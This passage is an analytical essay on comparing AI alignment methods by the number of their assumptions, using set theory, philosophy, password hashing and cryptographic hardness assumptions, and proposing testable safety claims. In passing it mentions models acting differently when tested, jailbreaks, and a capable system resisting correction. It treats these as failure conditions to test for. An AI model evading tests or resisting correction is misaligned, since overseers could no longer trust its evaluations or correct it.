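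Published totals come close to showing the same reversal. DeepMind's extended abstract has four assumptions and the introduction to the debate safety case has three, so debate has fewer. If low stakes and stability are added as separate items, debate has five and DeepMind has fewer. This is only an illustration, because the longer and shorter debate lists are not strictly equivalent and the two documents argue for different conclusions, but it does not rely on an invented item like the traffic light.

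The result applies only to the number of assumptions. If every assumption of X follows from the assumptions of Y, but some assumption of Y does not follow from those of X, then X assumes less than Y however we divide the two lists, and we can tell this without counting.

### A precedent from set theory

Mathematicians have accepted a far larger discrepancy for decades. Most take ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) as the foundation of their subject, and ZFC has infinitely many axioms. One group of axioms says, roughly, that if a rule assigns a set to each member of a given set, then those assigned sets also form a set. The language of ZFC cannot refer to all rules at once, so it needs a separate axiom for each of the infinitely many formulas that could express a rule. If ZFC is free of contradictions, no finite list of axioms in the same language has the same consequences.

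Von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory, or NBG, needs only finitely many axioms. It adds a second kind of object, the class, a collection that may be too large to be a set, such as the collection of all sets. A rule is then a class of pairs, so one axiom about classes covers every rule. A few more axioms allow classes to be built step by step, just as formulas are built up, and guarantee a class for every formula that generalizes only about sets.

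ZFC and NBG prove exactly the same theorems about sets, and if ZFC is free of contradictions, so is NBG. NBG also proves some statements about classes, so it proves slightly more than ZFC even though it has finitely many axioms and ZFC has infinitely many. Counting axioms would therefore wrongly suggest that NBG assumes much less.

The count varies even for ZFC alone. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but textbooks usually list about nine items because they write each infinite group of axioms as one template with a blank for a formula. Lists of alignment assumptions also contain templates. In the debate safety case, for example, "good human input" stands for a separate claim about each question a judge might face.

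The precedent has limits. Set theorists can prove how ZFC and NBG are related because both are written in formal languages. Two teams describing a training method in English usually cannot prove that their lists of assumptions are equivalent, and may not be sure that they are.

### Philosophers on counting hypotheses

The preference for few hypotheses is much older than AI safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes Aristotle, who held that, other things being equal, the better demonstration is the one "which derives from fewer postulates or hypotheses". It also quotes Einstein, who said science aims to deduce as many facts as possible from "the smallest possible number of hypotheses or axioms". Taken literally, Einstein's aim is trivial for any theory with finitely many axioms, since anyone can join them into one with "and".

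Philosophers have mostly concluded that the number of assumptions alone is not what people value in a simple theory. *On Some Aspects of Simplicity* (1990), a doctoral dissertation at Ohio State University, finds that one cannot assess a theory's simplicity "by merely counting the number of hypotheses and laws". One has to look at its structure and how its parts connect, and in particular at how far it unifies different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise defines this kind of simplicity as roughly the number and complexity of a theory's hypotheses. Under this definition, merging hypotheses does not automatically make a theory simpler, because the merged hypothesis is more complex. However, complexity is harder to measure than number.

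Counting things in the world is no easier than counting statements. In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, a chapter of his book on inductive reasoning, the philosopher John Norton argues that there is no general recipe for counting entities, processes or causes. His example is a gas, which one theory treats as a continuous fluid and another as a swarm of about 10²⁴ molecules. The fluid theory is more economical if the fluid counts as one thing, but the molecular theory is more economical if we count parts, because a continuous fluid has infinitely many and the swarm has finitely many.

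The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* describes a suspicion among sceptics that, for any two theories, one can find a way of evaluating simplicity that ranks either one as simpler. This is close to the ranking result. The article lists ten ways in which people call one theory simpler than another, which can conflict, and only one of them is having fewer extra assumptions. It concludes that one needs a principled restriction on which parts of a theory's content to consider. Quine makes the related point that which of two hypotheses is simpler may depend on which concepts one treats as basic.

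Nobody seems to have found a generally accepted measure of simplicity. Chibeni (2004), in *Notas sobre Philosophy of Natural Science, de Carl Hempel*, reports that Hempel examined several proposed criteria in 1966 and found none entirely adequate. De Melo (2024), in *The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice*, also argues that an objective metric is hard to determine.

These writers are discussing which scientific theory to believe, while someone choosing an alignment method wants to know which is less likely to fail. The difficulty about counting applies to both, since it does not depend on what the count is for. But most of these writers do not dismiss appeals to simplicity as nonsense, and Norton explains what people who make them are doing. A line of alternating left and right footprints on a beach suggests one bird, which is also the simplest explanation. Further along, dozens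 of tracks cross the sand. One bird could have made them all, and that would again be the explanation with the fewest birds, but anyone who knows beaches will infer a flock. Norton concludes that we rely on knowledge about birds in both cases, and that "simplest" was shorthand for that knowledge in the first. An engineer who prefers the plan with fewer assumptions may similarly be relying on knowledge of what the assumptions are, rather than on their number.

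### What a count encourages people to write

The lists so far have been equivalent. A different problem appears when the people writing a list know that readers will count its assumptions. Company A states one assumption for its chatbot, "the trained model generalises as intended", meaning that the model behaves in new situations the way its training was supposed to teach it. Company B uses the same method and has thought about what could go wrong. It lists twenty conditions, including that users after release ask roughly the kinds of questions that appeared in training, that the model does not behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and that a persistent user cannot talk it out of its trained behaviour.

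A reader who ranks by the count puts A, with one condition, ahead of B, with twenty. If B's researchers discover and report a twenty-first condition, B looks worse even though they now understand it better. Ranking this way gives researchers a reason to describe their conditions vaguely and not disclose new ones.

It is uncertain how strongly authors respond to this incentive. Buhl and colleagues numbered their defeaters and left evidence boxes visibly blank, although a shorter document would have looked better on a count. Researchers writing for other researchers gain credit for candour, and graders of companies' safety frameworks give marks for stating assumptions explicitly. The incentive should be stronger where a sale or an approval depends on the comparison and the reader has no time to check how the assumptions were counted.

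Company A's line has two separate faults that are easy to confuse. It merges many conditions, and it is vague. Company B could merge its conditions without being vague by writing "all twenty conditions in the appendix hold", which is one assumption but as precise as the twenty. The claim "The model's answers about aspirin doses are good enough" covers a single narrow matter, but it is vague because a reader cannot tell which error rate would make it false.

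Vagueness is the worse of the two for anyone checking a safety argument. If the model gives a strange answer after release, Company A can say that such answers were within what it intended, whereas B will find that one of its conditions has failed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. S. Peirce valued simple theories because people can most readily compare their consequences with observation, and so can discard them more easily if they are wrong. By that standard B's list is the simpler of the two, even though it has twenty items.

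The faults also need different remedies. If A's line merely merged several assumptions, A could divide it by some agreed rule, and its count could at least be compared fairly with B's. But the splitting results apply only to claims with a definite set of situations in which they are false, and "generalises as intended" has none. Before anyone could divide it, A would have to say what the model must never do, which would replace the line with a different one.

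## The case for counting, within limits

People who urge designers to make fewer assumptions usually aren't ranking rival designs by count. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral compares a design with an altered version of itself, so her comparison isn't affected by the fact that restating two different methods can reverse their ranking. To compare different methods, one analyst can ask the same fixed questions about each, but this is much harder to defend.

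### Deleting an assumption

Suppose the medicines company's list includes the three assumptions about rating and training, and a fourth that the leaflets from which the chatbot learned about medicines are accurate. An engineer notices that an inaccurate leaflet would do no harm, because the pharmacists would reject answers based on it. The company crosses out the fourth assumption, and the conclusion still follows from the other three.

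If all four assumptions are true, so are the three. But the three can be true when one of the four is false, because the pharmacists can be reliable while a leaflet is wrong. The list of three therefore assumes less than the list of four. Splitting the company's three assumptions into thirty that are together equivalent to them would not change this.

Deleting an assumption from a list makes the list assume less, provided that the remaining assumptions do not imply the deleted one. The longer list always entails the shorter, but the shorter entails the longer only if it implies the deleted assumption. In that case, the deletion does not reduce what is assumed. For example, a family that assumes both "the cabin is free all weekend" and "the cabin is free on Saturday" can cross out the second and still assume exactly what it did before.

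Unlike counting, ranking lists of assumptions by entailment leaves many pairs unranked, because often neither list entails the other. But it also reflects improvements that don't change the count. For example, AISI's researchers want debate to rely on a weaker assumption about human input, which would still count as one assumption.

The philosopher Elliott Sober draws a similar distinction. He divides Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more than necessary, into a razor of silence and a razor of denial. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's razor* explains that John Stuart Mill saw no point in explaining an event by A and B when A suffices. This is the razor of silence, because someone who follows it says nothing about B. The razor of denial prefers "A and not B" to "A and B". Only the razor of silence deletes an assumption, since "A and B" entails "A", while neither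 "A and B" nor "A and not B" entails the other.

Sober defends silence on the grounds that "A and B" is never more probable than "A" alone. In a 2018 review of Sober's book on the subject, the philosopher Velasco objects that the two don't compete, since a person can believe both. Giving up any belief makes it more likely that one's remaining beliefs are all true, and nobody takes that as a reason to give up beliefs. This seems right about belief, but it has less force against deleting assumptions from a safety argument. The company can still believe that its leaflets are accurate after it stops relying on this to show that the chatbot is safe.

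### Hashing passwords

The defenders' favorite example is harder to fit into this scheme. A system that stores its users' passwords as plain text relies on the assumption that no attacker can read the file. Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the system hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has the file still has nothing the system would accept as a password. In Coral's words, the designer no longer needs "an assumption that might be put under a lot of pressure".

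But the argument for the hashed system uses two other assumptions, that nobody can reverse the hash and that the passwords are hard to guess even for someone who has the file. In the plain-text system, the passwords only had to be hard to guess at the login page, where the system can limit attempts. Coral's limit of a trillion guesses applies only there. A thief with the file can guess on his own computers without any limit. If he can test ten billion passwords a second, he can try all 1,100 trillion possible passwords in about 31 hours.

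Hashing therefore replaces one assumption with two. Neither set of assumptions entails the other, because the file could stay secret even if someone broke the hash, and a thief could steal the file even if the hash and the passwords were both strong.

Hashing is still better because of what the assumptions are. "No attacker can read the file" depends on the disk, the operating system, the backups and everyone with administrator access, and a single bug or dishonest employee can make it false. The assumption about the hash concerns one published function that protects many systems and that cryptographers everywhere can try to break, so evidence about it accumulates.

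Designers themselves can also strengthen the assumption about guessing. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a password that is a user's only protection must have at least 15 characters, and organizations must reject commonly used or compromised passwords. They must also use a hashing scheme with an adjustable "cost factor", which sets how much computing each guess takes, and should raise it as computers get faster. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, trying 1,100 trillion passwords would take one computer about 3.6 million years and ten thousand computers about 360 years.

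Coral does not actually stop protecting the file. She keeps it unreadable as a second line of defense, in case the hash "is secretly broken". The passwords in her full design are safe from a thief if the file stays secret, or if the hash holds and the passwords are hard to guess. The old assumption, that the file stays secret, entails this either-or statement, and the statement doesn't entail the old assumption. So her full design does assume less than the plain-text system, although its safety argument now mentions three things instead of one. (Strictly, it also assumes that the hashing code has no fault that lets wrong passwords through, which testers can check.)

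MIRI's dialogue also includes a case that comes closer to really deleting an assumption. Companies used to send customers email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that any reply would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies and undeliverable messages, some of which contained bank statements. A company that uses an address at its own domain does not need that assumption. It does need to keep control of its domain, but it already relied on that for the rest of its email, so its list of assumptions gets shorter.

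### Removing an assumption or adding a check

Amber, the philanthropist in the dialogue, would rather encrypt the password file and hide the key separately, so that a thief has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't hide seven keys in seven places. By the entailment test, each extra key is an improvement, because the file is safe if any one key stays hidden. But someone who has found the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which will also get them the other keys. Each key also needs its own code, and a bug in that code may be what lets the thief read the disk. Adding a check can make the original assumption less likely to be true.

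Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the risk left by a set of safety techniques depends heavily on whether they fail together. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently and harm occurs only when all of them fail. If they always fail together, the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique.

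Removing an assumption does not rely on this kind of independence, which is the best reason to prefer it to adding a check. The preference is not absolute, and Coral agrees that fallbacks are useful, but she wants one main defense that is meant to work by itself. She imagines an amateur who encrypts a message with twenty home-made codes in a row, thinking they can't all be breakable, and an intern at the National Security Agency who breaks them all in an afternoon. According to LessWrong's wiki, a designer could keep finding and patching weak points forever without having a positive argument that the system is secure.

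Dung and Mai doubt that AI alignment has a main defense of this kind. They think no single technique guarantees enough safety, so they favor combining several and putting research into those that fail under different conditions from the rest, even if such techniques are less reliable individually. Their own analysis, which they call exploratory, tentatively finds that techniques share many failure modes. Their doubt is a fair reply to Coral, because nobody has yet found an equivalent of hashing for the assumption that people can judge an AI system's work. Debate is an attempt at one, but it still needs good human input.

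### One template for every method

Most of the sceptic's examples depend on authors dividing their own lists as they like. An analyst can prevent this by writing a template of fixed headings or questions before looking at any method, and then applying it to all of them. Dung and Mai do something like this when they check seven alignment techniques, from training on human ratings to debate, against the same seven failure modes. They use the grid to find out which techniques fail together, not to score them.

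The seven failure modes were deliberately chosen because they could affect many kinds of technique, so counting them would be a poor way to score alignment methods. The list leaves out conditions specific to one family, such as the possibility that in a debate it is no easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods. This makes sense for the list's purpose, but the count would miss an assumption on which debate depends completely.

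Two ways of building the medicines chatbot illustrate how a template affects a ranking. The rating method is the one already described, involving pharmacists. In the lookup method, the company buys a finished chatbot, which finds the relevant entry in a drug database and displays it. Each method has three essential assumptions. One analyst sorts them by the component they concern: people, reference data, model or software. Another sorts them by stage: preparation, training or use. Both analysts then count how many headings contain at least one of a method's assumptions.

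| Method and assumption | Component | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Rating: the pharmacists approve only true answers | People | Preparation |
| Rating: training leaves the chatbot giving only answers they would approve | Model | Training |
| Rating: the chatbot goes on doing so after release | Model | Use |
| **Rating: headings used** | **2** | **3** |
| Lookup: the database entries are true | Reference data | Preparation |
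| Lookup: the chatbot picks the entry that answers the question | Model | Use |
| Lookup: the software displays the entry unaltered | Software | Use |
| **Lookup: headings used** | **3** | **2** |

The rating method looks better when assumptions are divided by component, and the lookup method looks better when they are divided by stage. Both templates are reasonable, and each analyst applied a single template to both methods. Using one template for both methods prevents an author from making one look better by merging its assumptions, but whoever writes the template still chooses how to divide them.

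A template count is safe when one method's list of assumptions is the other's with one deleted. The longer list fills every heading that the shorter one does, so the shorter list never gets the higher count. The two counts tie if the deleted assumption shared a heading with another.

In a stricter kind of template, the items are fixed claims, and the analyst ticks a claim if the method's assumptions entail it. Method X's count is then never higher than method Y's, whichever template of this kind is used, exactly when Y's assumptions entail X's. If they do, every claim ticked for X is also ticked for Y. If they don't, X gets the higher count on a template whose only item is X's assumptions joined by "and", because X gets a tick and Y does not. When neither method's assumptions entail the other's, the ranking therefore depends at least partly on who wrote the template.

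Computer security researchers have tried this on real products. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003) score versions of Microsoft Windows by adding up weighted instances of 20 kinds of feature that attackers tend to use, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts. With its web server installed, Windows NT 4.0 scored 598.3, and after administrators had followed a security checklist it scored 395.4. The lower score agrees with experience, since the Code Red worm did not affect systems set up this way. Much of the checklist involves switching off services and deleting unnecessary accounts, so this is close to comparing a list with the same list after some items are deleted.

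Howard and his co-authors are cautious about comparing systems by their totals. Two systems can get the same total but be exposed to quite different attacks if one has many features of one kind and none of another, and the second has the reverse. They think it more precise to say that one system runs fewer services by default than that its total is lower. Using the score to compare Windows with Linux would be "a big mistake", because the relevant features and the likely attackers both differ. Even two versions of Windows are comparable only if both face the same threats.

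### Finding what is missing

The same work shows that counting can help reveal what a list has left out. Howard had originally listed 17 kinds of feature. When Pincus and Wing sorted them into more abstract categories, they noticed that he had left out things that help an attack without being its target, such as the engines that run scripts in web pages and email. They added three items. Windows had not changed, but its scores now covered more of what an attacker could use. In their terms, Howard's 17 items came down to 13 types of target, so the same revision both lowered and raised the count, but its useful result was finding the three missing items.

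The chatbot templates can expose gaps in the same way. The rating method has nothing under "software". An analyst who sees the empty heading might ask whether the program that records the pharmacists' ratings attaches each one to the right answer. If nobody has checked, the method has a fourth assumption, and its count by component rises to three, the same as the lookup method's.

Howard and his co-authors also suggest that an engineer who finds surprisingly many open connections or administrator accounts should reconsider the design decisions behind them. They advise researchers to count what is countable and then use the numbers qualitatively, for example to compare configurations of one system.

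None of this shows whether a buyer should choose the rating chatbot or the lookup chatbot, because their assumptions are about different things and neither list implies the other. The buyer would have to find out how often the pharmacists miss a wrong dose, how often the database is out of date, and how much harm each kind of error does.

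## The proposal to state assumptions as testable claims

A buyer choosing between the rating chatbot and the lookup chatbot needs assumptions definite enough to check. One proposal is to list an assumption only if its author can describe in advance an observation that would refute it. "The pharmacists are reliable" is too vague to qualify, but the company can test "The pharmacists catch at least 99 of every 100 wrong doses" by slipping 1,000 wrong answers into their work and counting how many they approve.

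The rule also excludes Company A's claim that "the trained model generalises as intended", since no observation would refute it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies a similar standard to the whole field. It treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and holds that the 0.1% of cases that failed on a benchmark are more informative than the 99.9% score.

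Cryptographers have worked this idea out furthest, because nearly all their security proofs rely on something unproven.

### Hardness assumptions

A hardness assumption is a claim that some computation takes more time than any attacker has. The standard example is factoring. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Mathematicians can't yet prove that no such method exists, so cryptographers assume that none does.

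The full assumption is that, for primes of a given size, no program running for at most time t finds the two prime factors of a randomly chosen product with probability greater than ε. If a system is proved secure under this assumption, anyone who breaks the system has in effect found a fast way to factor, which shows that the assumption is false.

Such a proof is only as good as its assumption. The cryptographer Moni Naor illustrates this with an invented conversation in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003). Alice tells Bob that she has designed a new digital signature scheme, and Bob asks what it assumes. She answers that it uses a new function and a new hash, and that she assumes a forger who has seen many signatures still can't produce another one. This may be no weaker than assuming that the signature scheme is secure.

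### Naor's public challenges

Naor proposes classifying assumptions by how hard it would be to show that they are false. He imagines the designer publishing a challenge, a puzzle that somebody could solve if the assumption were false. The puzzle should be short and a solution quick to check, ideally by anyone, so that nobody has to trust a referee who holds a secret answer.

Even for factoring, the puzzle must be chosen with care. Suppose ε is one in a million, and two in every million products are easy to factor. The assumption is then false. But if the designer publishes one random product, it will almost certainly be hard to factor, and the puzzle will go unsolved. Naor instead proposes publishing a hash function and a target value, and asking for any two primes whose product hashes to the target. So many products hash to the target that an easy one is very likely among them, and someone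 who can factor the easy ones can search until they find it. To check the answer, the referee confirms that both numbers are prime, multiplies them and computes the hash.

Other assumptions don't permit such a compact puzzle, and Naor sorts them into four categories.

| Category | What it takes to check a refutation | Naor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | A short puzzle and a quick check, even when ε is tiny | Factoring |
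| Falsifiable | A puzzle whose length grows as ε shrinks | RSA |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Running the attacker's own program many times | Difference RSA |
| None of these | Nobody knows a procedure | Knowledge of exponent |

The RSA problem, which underlies a widely used encryption system, is to find a number whose e-th power leaves a given remainder when divided by a product of two primes. The hashing trick fails here because an RSA solution, unlike a pair of prime factors, doesn't prove that the puzzle had the right form, so the designer has to publish about 1/ε puzzles and ask for a solution to any one of them. In difference RSA, the attacker may first request worked examples and choose part of each one. Those choices can't be known when a puzzle is published, so a referee has to run the attacker's program and answer its requests.

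The knowledge-of-exponent assumption fails for a different reason. An attacker is given two numbers, g and h, and has to output g^z and h^z for some power z. The assumption is that the only way to do this is to pick z first, so that for every program that outputs such pairs, there is another that outputs the same pairs along with z. To refute this, someone would have to produce a program of the first kind and show that no matching program of the second kind exists, and nobody knows how to do that.

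Debate's assumption about obfuscated arguments has a similar form, namely that for every false argument, some feasible search would find the flaw. If a false argument won a debate, researchers would know that the debaters had missed the flaw, but to refute the assumption they would still have to show that no feasible search could have found it.

These categories are more informative than a count. Naor finds a security proof interesting when its assumption is efficiently falsifiable but the security claim it proves apparently is not. Such a proof replaces one assumption, "this system is secure", with another, such as "factoring is hard", so the number of assumptions stays at one.

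Among the limits Naor lists is that his classification ignores how long and how hard people have tried to break an assumption, although failed attempts are a major reason for trusting it. An unsolved puzzle is evidence for an assumption only if capable people have tried to solve it.

### Assuming that the scheme is secure

Alice's assumption is testable by Naor's weaker standard. A referee could run a forger's program, supply the signatures it requests, and check whether it produces a new one. If assumptions only had to be testable, Alice could therefore assume her own conclusion.

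Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, describe a sharp increase in new assumptions that are hard to define and sometimes hard to separate from the constructions that use them. Their governing principle is to rely on hardness assumptions that are independent of the construction, which rules out simply assuming that a scheme is secure. "Factoring is hard" meets this standard because it makes sense to someone who has never heard of the schemes that rely on it. The evidence for it is also better, since everyone who tries to factor large numbers tests every system that depends on it.

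Practitioners do not always follow this principle. Naor observes that common block ciphers such as AES, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, seem to offer no assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". People use them because they are several orders of magnitude faster than anything built on factoring. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, a note connected with a 2013 panel discussion, the cryptographer Oded Goldreich accepts that practitioners must weigh the drawbacks of safer assumptions. He insists only that theorists state the condition each result relies on, and he pictures the field as a graph of which assumptions imply which.

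In alignment, the competitor who assumed only that "the rating process works as intended" made the same mistake as Alice. The company's assumption about its pharmacists is independent in Goldwasser and Kalai's sense, because an examiner could test the pharmacists before any chatbot existed. The other two assumptions are about what this training does to this chatbot. Most assumptions that alignment researchers make about training are of this kind, so a strict rule of independence would leave them few they could use. The rule is more useful for spotting assumptions that are nearly the same as the conclusion.

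### One assumption for a whole family

Cryptographers have also merged large numbers of assumptions while keeping many of the merged ones testable. Many of their systems use a group, which here means a collection of elements that are all powers of one element g. Anyone can multiply elements together, but cryptographers believe that finding x from gˣ is hard. An attacker who sees g, gˣ and gʸ, but not x or y, can easily compute g to the power 3x + 2y by multiplying three copies of gˣ by two copies of gʸ. Cryptographers believe that computing g to the power xy from the same information is hard, and a common method for agreeing on a secret key relies on this assumption.

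Each choice of what the attacker sees and must compute gives a different assumption, and researchers kept inventing new ones. *The Uber-Assumption Family* (Boyen, 2008) extends a template that Boyen had developed with Dan Boneh and Eu-Jin Goh. The exponents that the attacker sees are polynomials in secret numbers, and the target exponent is another polynomial. If the attacker can't reach the target by routine combinations such as 3x + 2y, then computing it is assumed to be hard. This single "uber-assumption" covers infinitely many assumptions.

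That line hides large differences in strength. Bauer, Fuchsbauer and Loss (2020), in *A Classification of Computational Assumptions in the Algebraic Group Model*, study attackers who can build new group elements only by combining the ones they have received. Against these attackers, every assumption in the family follows from the difficulty of finding a secret z given g raised to the powers z, z², and so on up to z^q. A higher q gives the attacker more information, so assuming that the problem is still hard is a stronger assumption. The q that a proof needs depends on the degrees of the polynomials involved. Bauer and colleagues also show that no proof of the kind they consider can derive the assumption for q + 1 from the assumption for q. A designer who needs q = 2 and one who needs q = 50 can still both write "the uber-assumption" and count it as one assumption.

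Merging assumptions helps cryptographers because one general proof replaces many special ones, and because an attack on any member of the family refutes the merged assumption, so attackers can choose the easiest target. But in *Déjà Q*, Chase and Meiklejohn (2014) point out that the assumptions in the family that grow with a number like q are stronger than their fixed counterparts and require larger parameter sizes. *The Uber-Knowledge Assumption* extends the family to knowledge-type problems, for which Naor could find no challenge.

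### Rewriting "generalises as intended"

Company A now has to make its one line testable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats a general claim that a system is acceptably safe as "a placeholder for more specific subclaims". "The trained model generalises as intended" is a placeholder in the same way. A's engineers ask which strange answers would worry them after release, and write four claims:

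| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to users' questions state a wrong dose | Checkers find 20 or more wrong doses in 10,000 randomly chosen answers |
| The chatbot is no less accurate when nothing suggests that it is being tested | The same 10,000 questions produce at least 20 more wrong doses without signs of a test than with them |
| No user can talk the chatbot into recommending more than the licensed maximum dose | One conversation in which it does so |
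| The chatbot gives no dose for a medicine licensed after its training ended | One answer that gives such a dose |

The threshold of 20 in the top row allows for bad luck. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the checkers would find about 10 wrong doses on average, and 20 or more only about three times in a thousand.

The count has gone from one to four, and it should probably be five, because the engineers also assume that no other kind of failure matters. A harmful answer about something other than doses would refute that assumption. The company's conclusion has also changed, from a promise that every answer would be true to a promise about doses with a known tolerance for error. A buyer can now see what A is promising, but a buyer who counts assumptions will think A's chatbot has become worse.

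The four claims also differ in how easily outsiders could refute them. The claim about persistent users comes close to Naor's ideal, because A could publish the chatbot, offer a prize and check any submitted conversation in a minute. Testing the claim about users' questions requires A's records of what users asked. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, describes a similar problem with the claim that a training method makes a model refuse 99% of "jailbreak" attempts, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. In the typical case the paper describes, outsiders cannot check this claim, despite its precise figure, because the developer has withheld the jailbreak prompts and the scoring rules are missing.

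*Position* (2026), which argues that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI systems needs stronger evidence, offers a checklist that A could have used. Researchers should define the behaviour in measurable terms in one to three sentences, state the rule for success and failure, list two to five other explanations for the same pattern, and include control cases that look similar but should not count. For A's second claim, another explanation is that the chatbot might make more mistakes without signs of a test simply because the wording is different. To control for this, researchers could reword the questions in a way unrelated to testing and check whether accuracy falls by as much.

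### Merging testable claims

Requiring assumptions to be testable does not stop people from merging them. An observation that shows P is false also shows that "P and Q" is false, whatever Q is. Company A could therefore write "fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers state a wrong dose, and the trained model generalises as intended". Twenty wrong doses would refute this sentence, so it meets the rule even though its second half is still vague.

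A stricter rule solves this problem by requiring that, for every way the claim could be false, some observation would reveal it. Naor's definitions already meet this rule, since they require that if the assumption is false, somebody can solve the challenge with high probability. Company A's sentence fails the rule because its second half could be false even if all the doses were correct.

But two claims that each pass the stricter rule also pass it when merged. If the merged claim is false, at least one of the two is false, and an observation that refutes either one also refutes the merged claim. With Naor's puzzles, the designer would publish the puzzles for both claims and accept a solution to either. So Company A can write "all four claims in the table are true", which is precise, fully testable and counts as one assumption.

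Requiring assumptions to be testable does little to limit how they can be split. The company can split its claim about wrong doses by whether it is raining in Lisbon, and checkers with a rain gauge could refute either half. If the engineers had instead split it by whether the number of stars is even, neither half would be testable, because too many wrong doses would show that one half was false but not which one. The requirement therefore excludes splits based on unobservable facts but allows any based on the weather, dice or traffic lights.

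Defenders of the rule can accept all this, since they wanted to keep out assumptions that nobody could check, and the stricter version does so. A team that tests its assumptions also has a reason not to merge too many of them. If a single line covers four claims and fails, the team has to find out which claim was wrong before it knows what to fix.

### Dividing a test

Counting the tests instead of the claims would not settle the number, because tests can also be divided. The company can test its chatbot on all 500 medicines at once or run a separate test for each.

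If checkers find no wrong dose in 3,000 randomly chosen answers, the company can be about 95% confident that the chatbot's overall error rate is below 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident about each of the 500 medicines separately, it needs 3,000 answers for each, or 1.5 million in total. The overall claim can also be true even when the claim about one medicine is false. Suppose the chatbot gets the dose wrong in 40% of its answers about one medicine and never errs on the other 499. If users ask about all of them equally often, the overall error rate is only 0.08%, but patients taking that one medicine are in serious danger.

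Once claims include thresholds, replacing 500 separate claims with one about the average visibly weakens what the company has assumed. A writer can still merge them without loss by writing "fewer than 1 in 1,000 for every one of the 500 medicines", but testing that one line would take the same 1.5 million answers. The amount of testing a list requires is therefore harder to disguise than the list's length, though it doesn't measure how likely the assumptions are to be true.

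Every test also relies on further assumptions, so no observation refutes a claim entirely by itself. If the checkers report 25 wrong doses, the company can reply that they misread the leaflets or that the sample was unusual. The usual remedy is to settle such questions in advance. Navaie proposes that alignment researchers register their hypotheses and analysis plans before they see any results, and commission at least one hostile attempt to replicate every major safety claim. The further assumptions remain, but a company can't wait for an unwelcome result before raising them.

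Few researchers seem to do this yet. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person scored the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite one of these checks could be as high as about 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations substantively, which is easier than getting an outside test.

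### Claims that nobody can test yet

Some of the most important assumptions in alignment have no adequate test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI system is aligned. Researchers have to study proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results show about the system. The assumption that "the system will still accept correction when it is more capable than its overseers" would clearly be refuted if such a system resisted correction, but by then it may be too late to respond.

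Current systems raise a milder form of the problem. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 178 candidate statements from the documentation of AI models and found that only 56 were safety claims. Outsiders couldn't test some of these by putting questions to the model, because the claims concerned internal information, a single component such as a filter, or an evaluation that outsiders couldn't repeat. The developer may be able to test such claims, whereas nobody can yet test the claim about accepting correction.

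If a list includes only testable claims, it leaves out untestable assumptions that the safety argument still uses, and these are the worst ones. It is better to list every essential assumption, each with either the observation that would refute it or "none known". Naor's fourth category does this for cryptography, and the blank evidence boxes in the debate safety case nearly do the same for alignment.

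Researchers can also replace part of an untestable claim with something they can check. They might train a small model to pursue a hidden aim and see whether their detection method finds it. Their safety argument then needs two assumptions, that the method works on the small model and that it works on a much more capable one whose aims nobody planted. The count rises from one to two, but they can test the first, and they know the remaining doubt is about the second.

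A claim can be divided by time in the same way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the assumption that AI capability grows with computing power and data. It classes this as a "felicitous falsehood", a statement that is not strictly true but true enough for its purpose. Historical data support the assumption for the past, but it may stop being true enough for future systems, up to those far beyond human ability, so the paper marks a possible defeater. This is a problem for a strict rule of refutation. Some observation has probably already refuted the literal statement, but safety teams would be foolish to discard it for that reason. Instead, they would have to say how far capability could depart from the trend before their argument failed.

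In 2003, Naor hoped that cryptographers would make falsifiable assumptions about the abilities of human users, who are often called the weakest link in security, and prove systems secure on that basis. Alignment methods that depend on human judges also need falsifiable assumptions about people's abilities. The weaker assumption about human input that AISI's researchers have in mind would be partly testable, because they could check how often people are right on questions with known answers. It would be much harder to test on the questions where people most need an AI system's help, because nobody knows the answers to those.

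## The proposal to find a canonical decomposition

Requiring tests keeps some claims off a list but does not settle where one assumption ends and the next begins. A canonical decomposition would settle this by dividing the assumptions according to a rule that gives everyone the same parts. Whole numbers can be divided this way into primes. You can write 60 as 6 × 10 or as 4 × 15, but if you keep dividing you always end up with 2, 2, 3 and 5.

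We have some reason to hope that assumptions have natural units too. Nobody seriously listing a chatbot's assumptions would write "the pharmacists are reliable or it is raining in Lisbon", and most people would agree that "the cabin is free and the car will start" is two assumptions. If people agree this easily, they may be following a rule that somebody could write down.

### Friedman's independently acceptable laws

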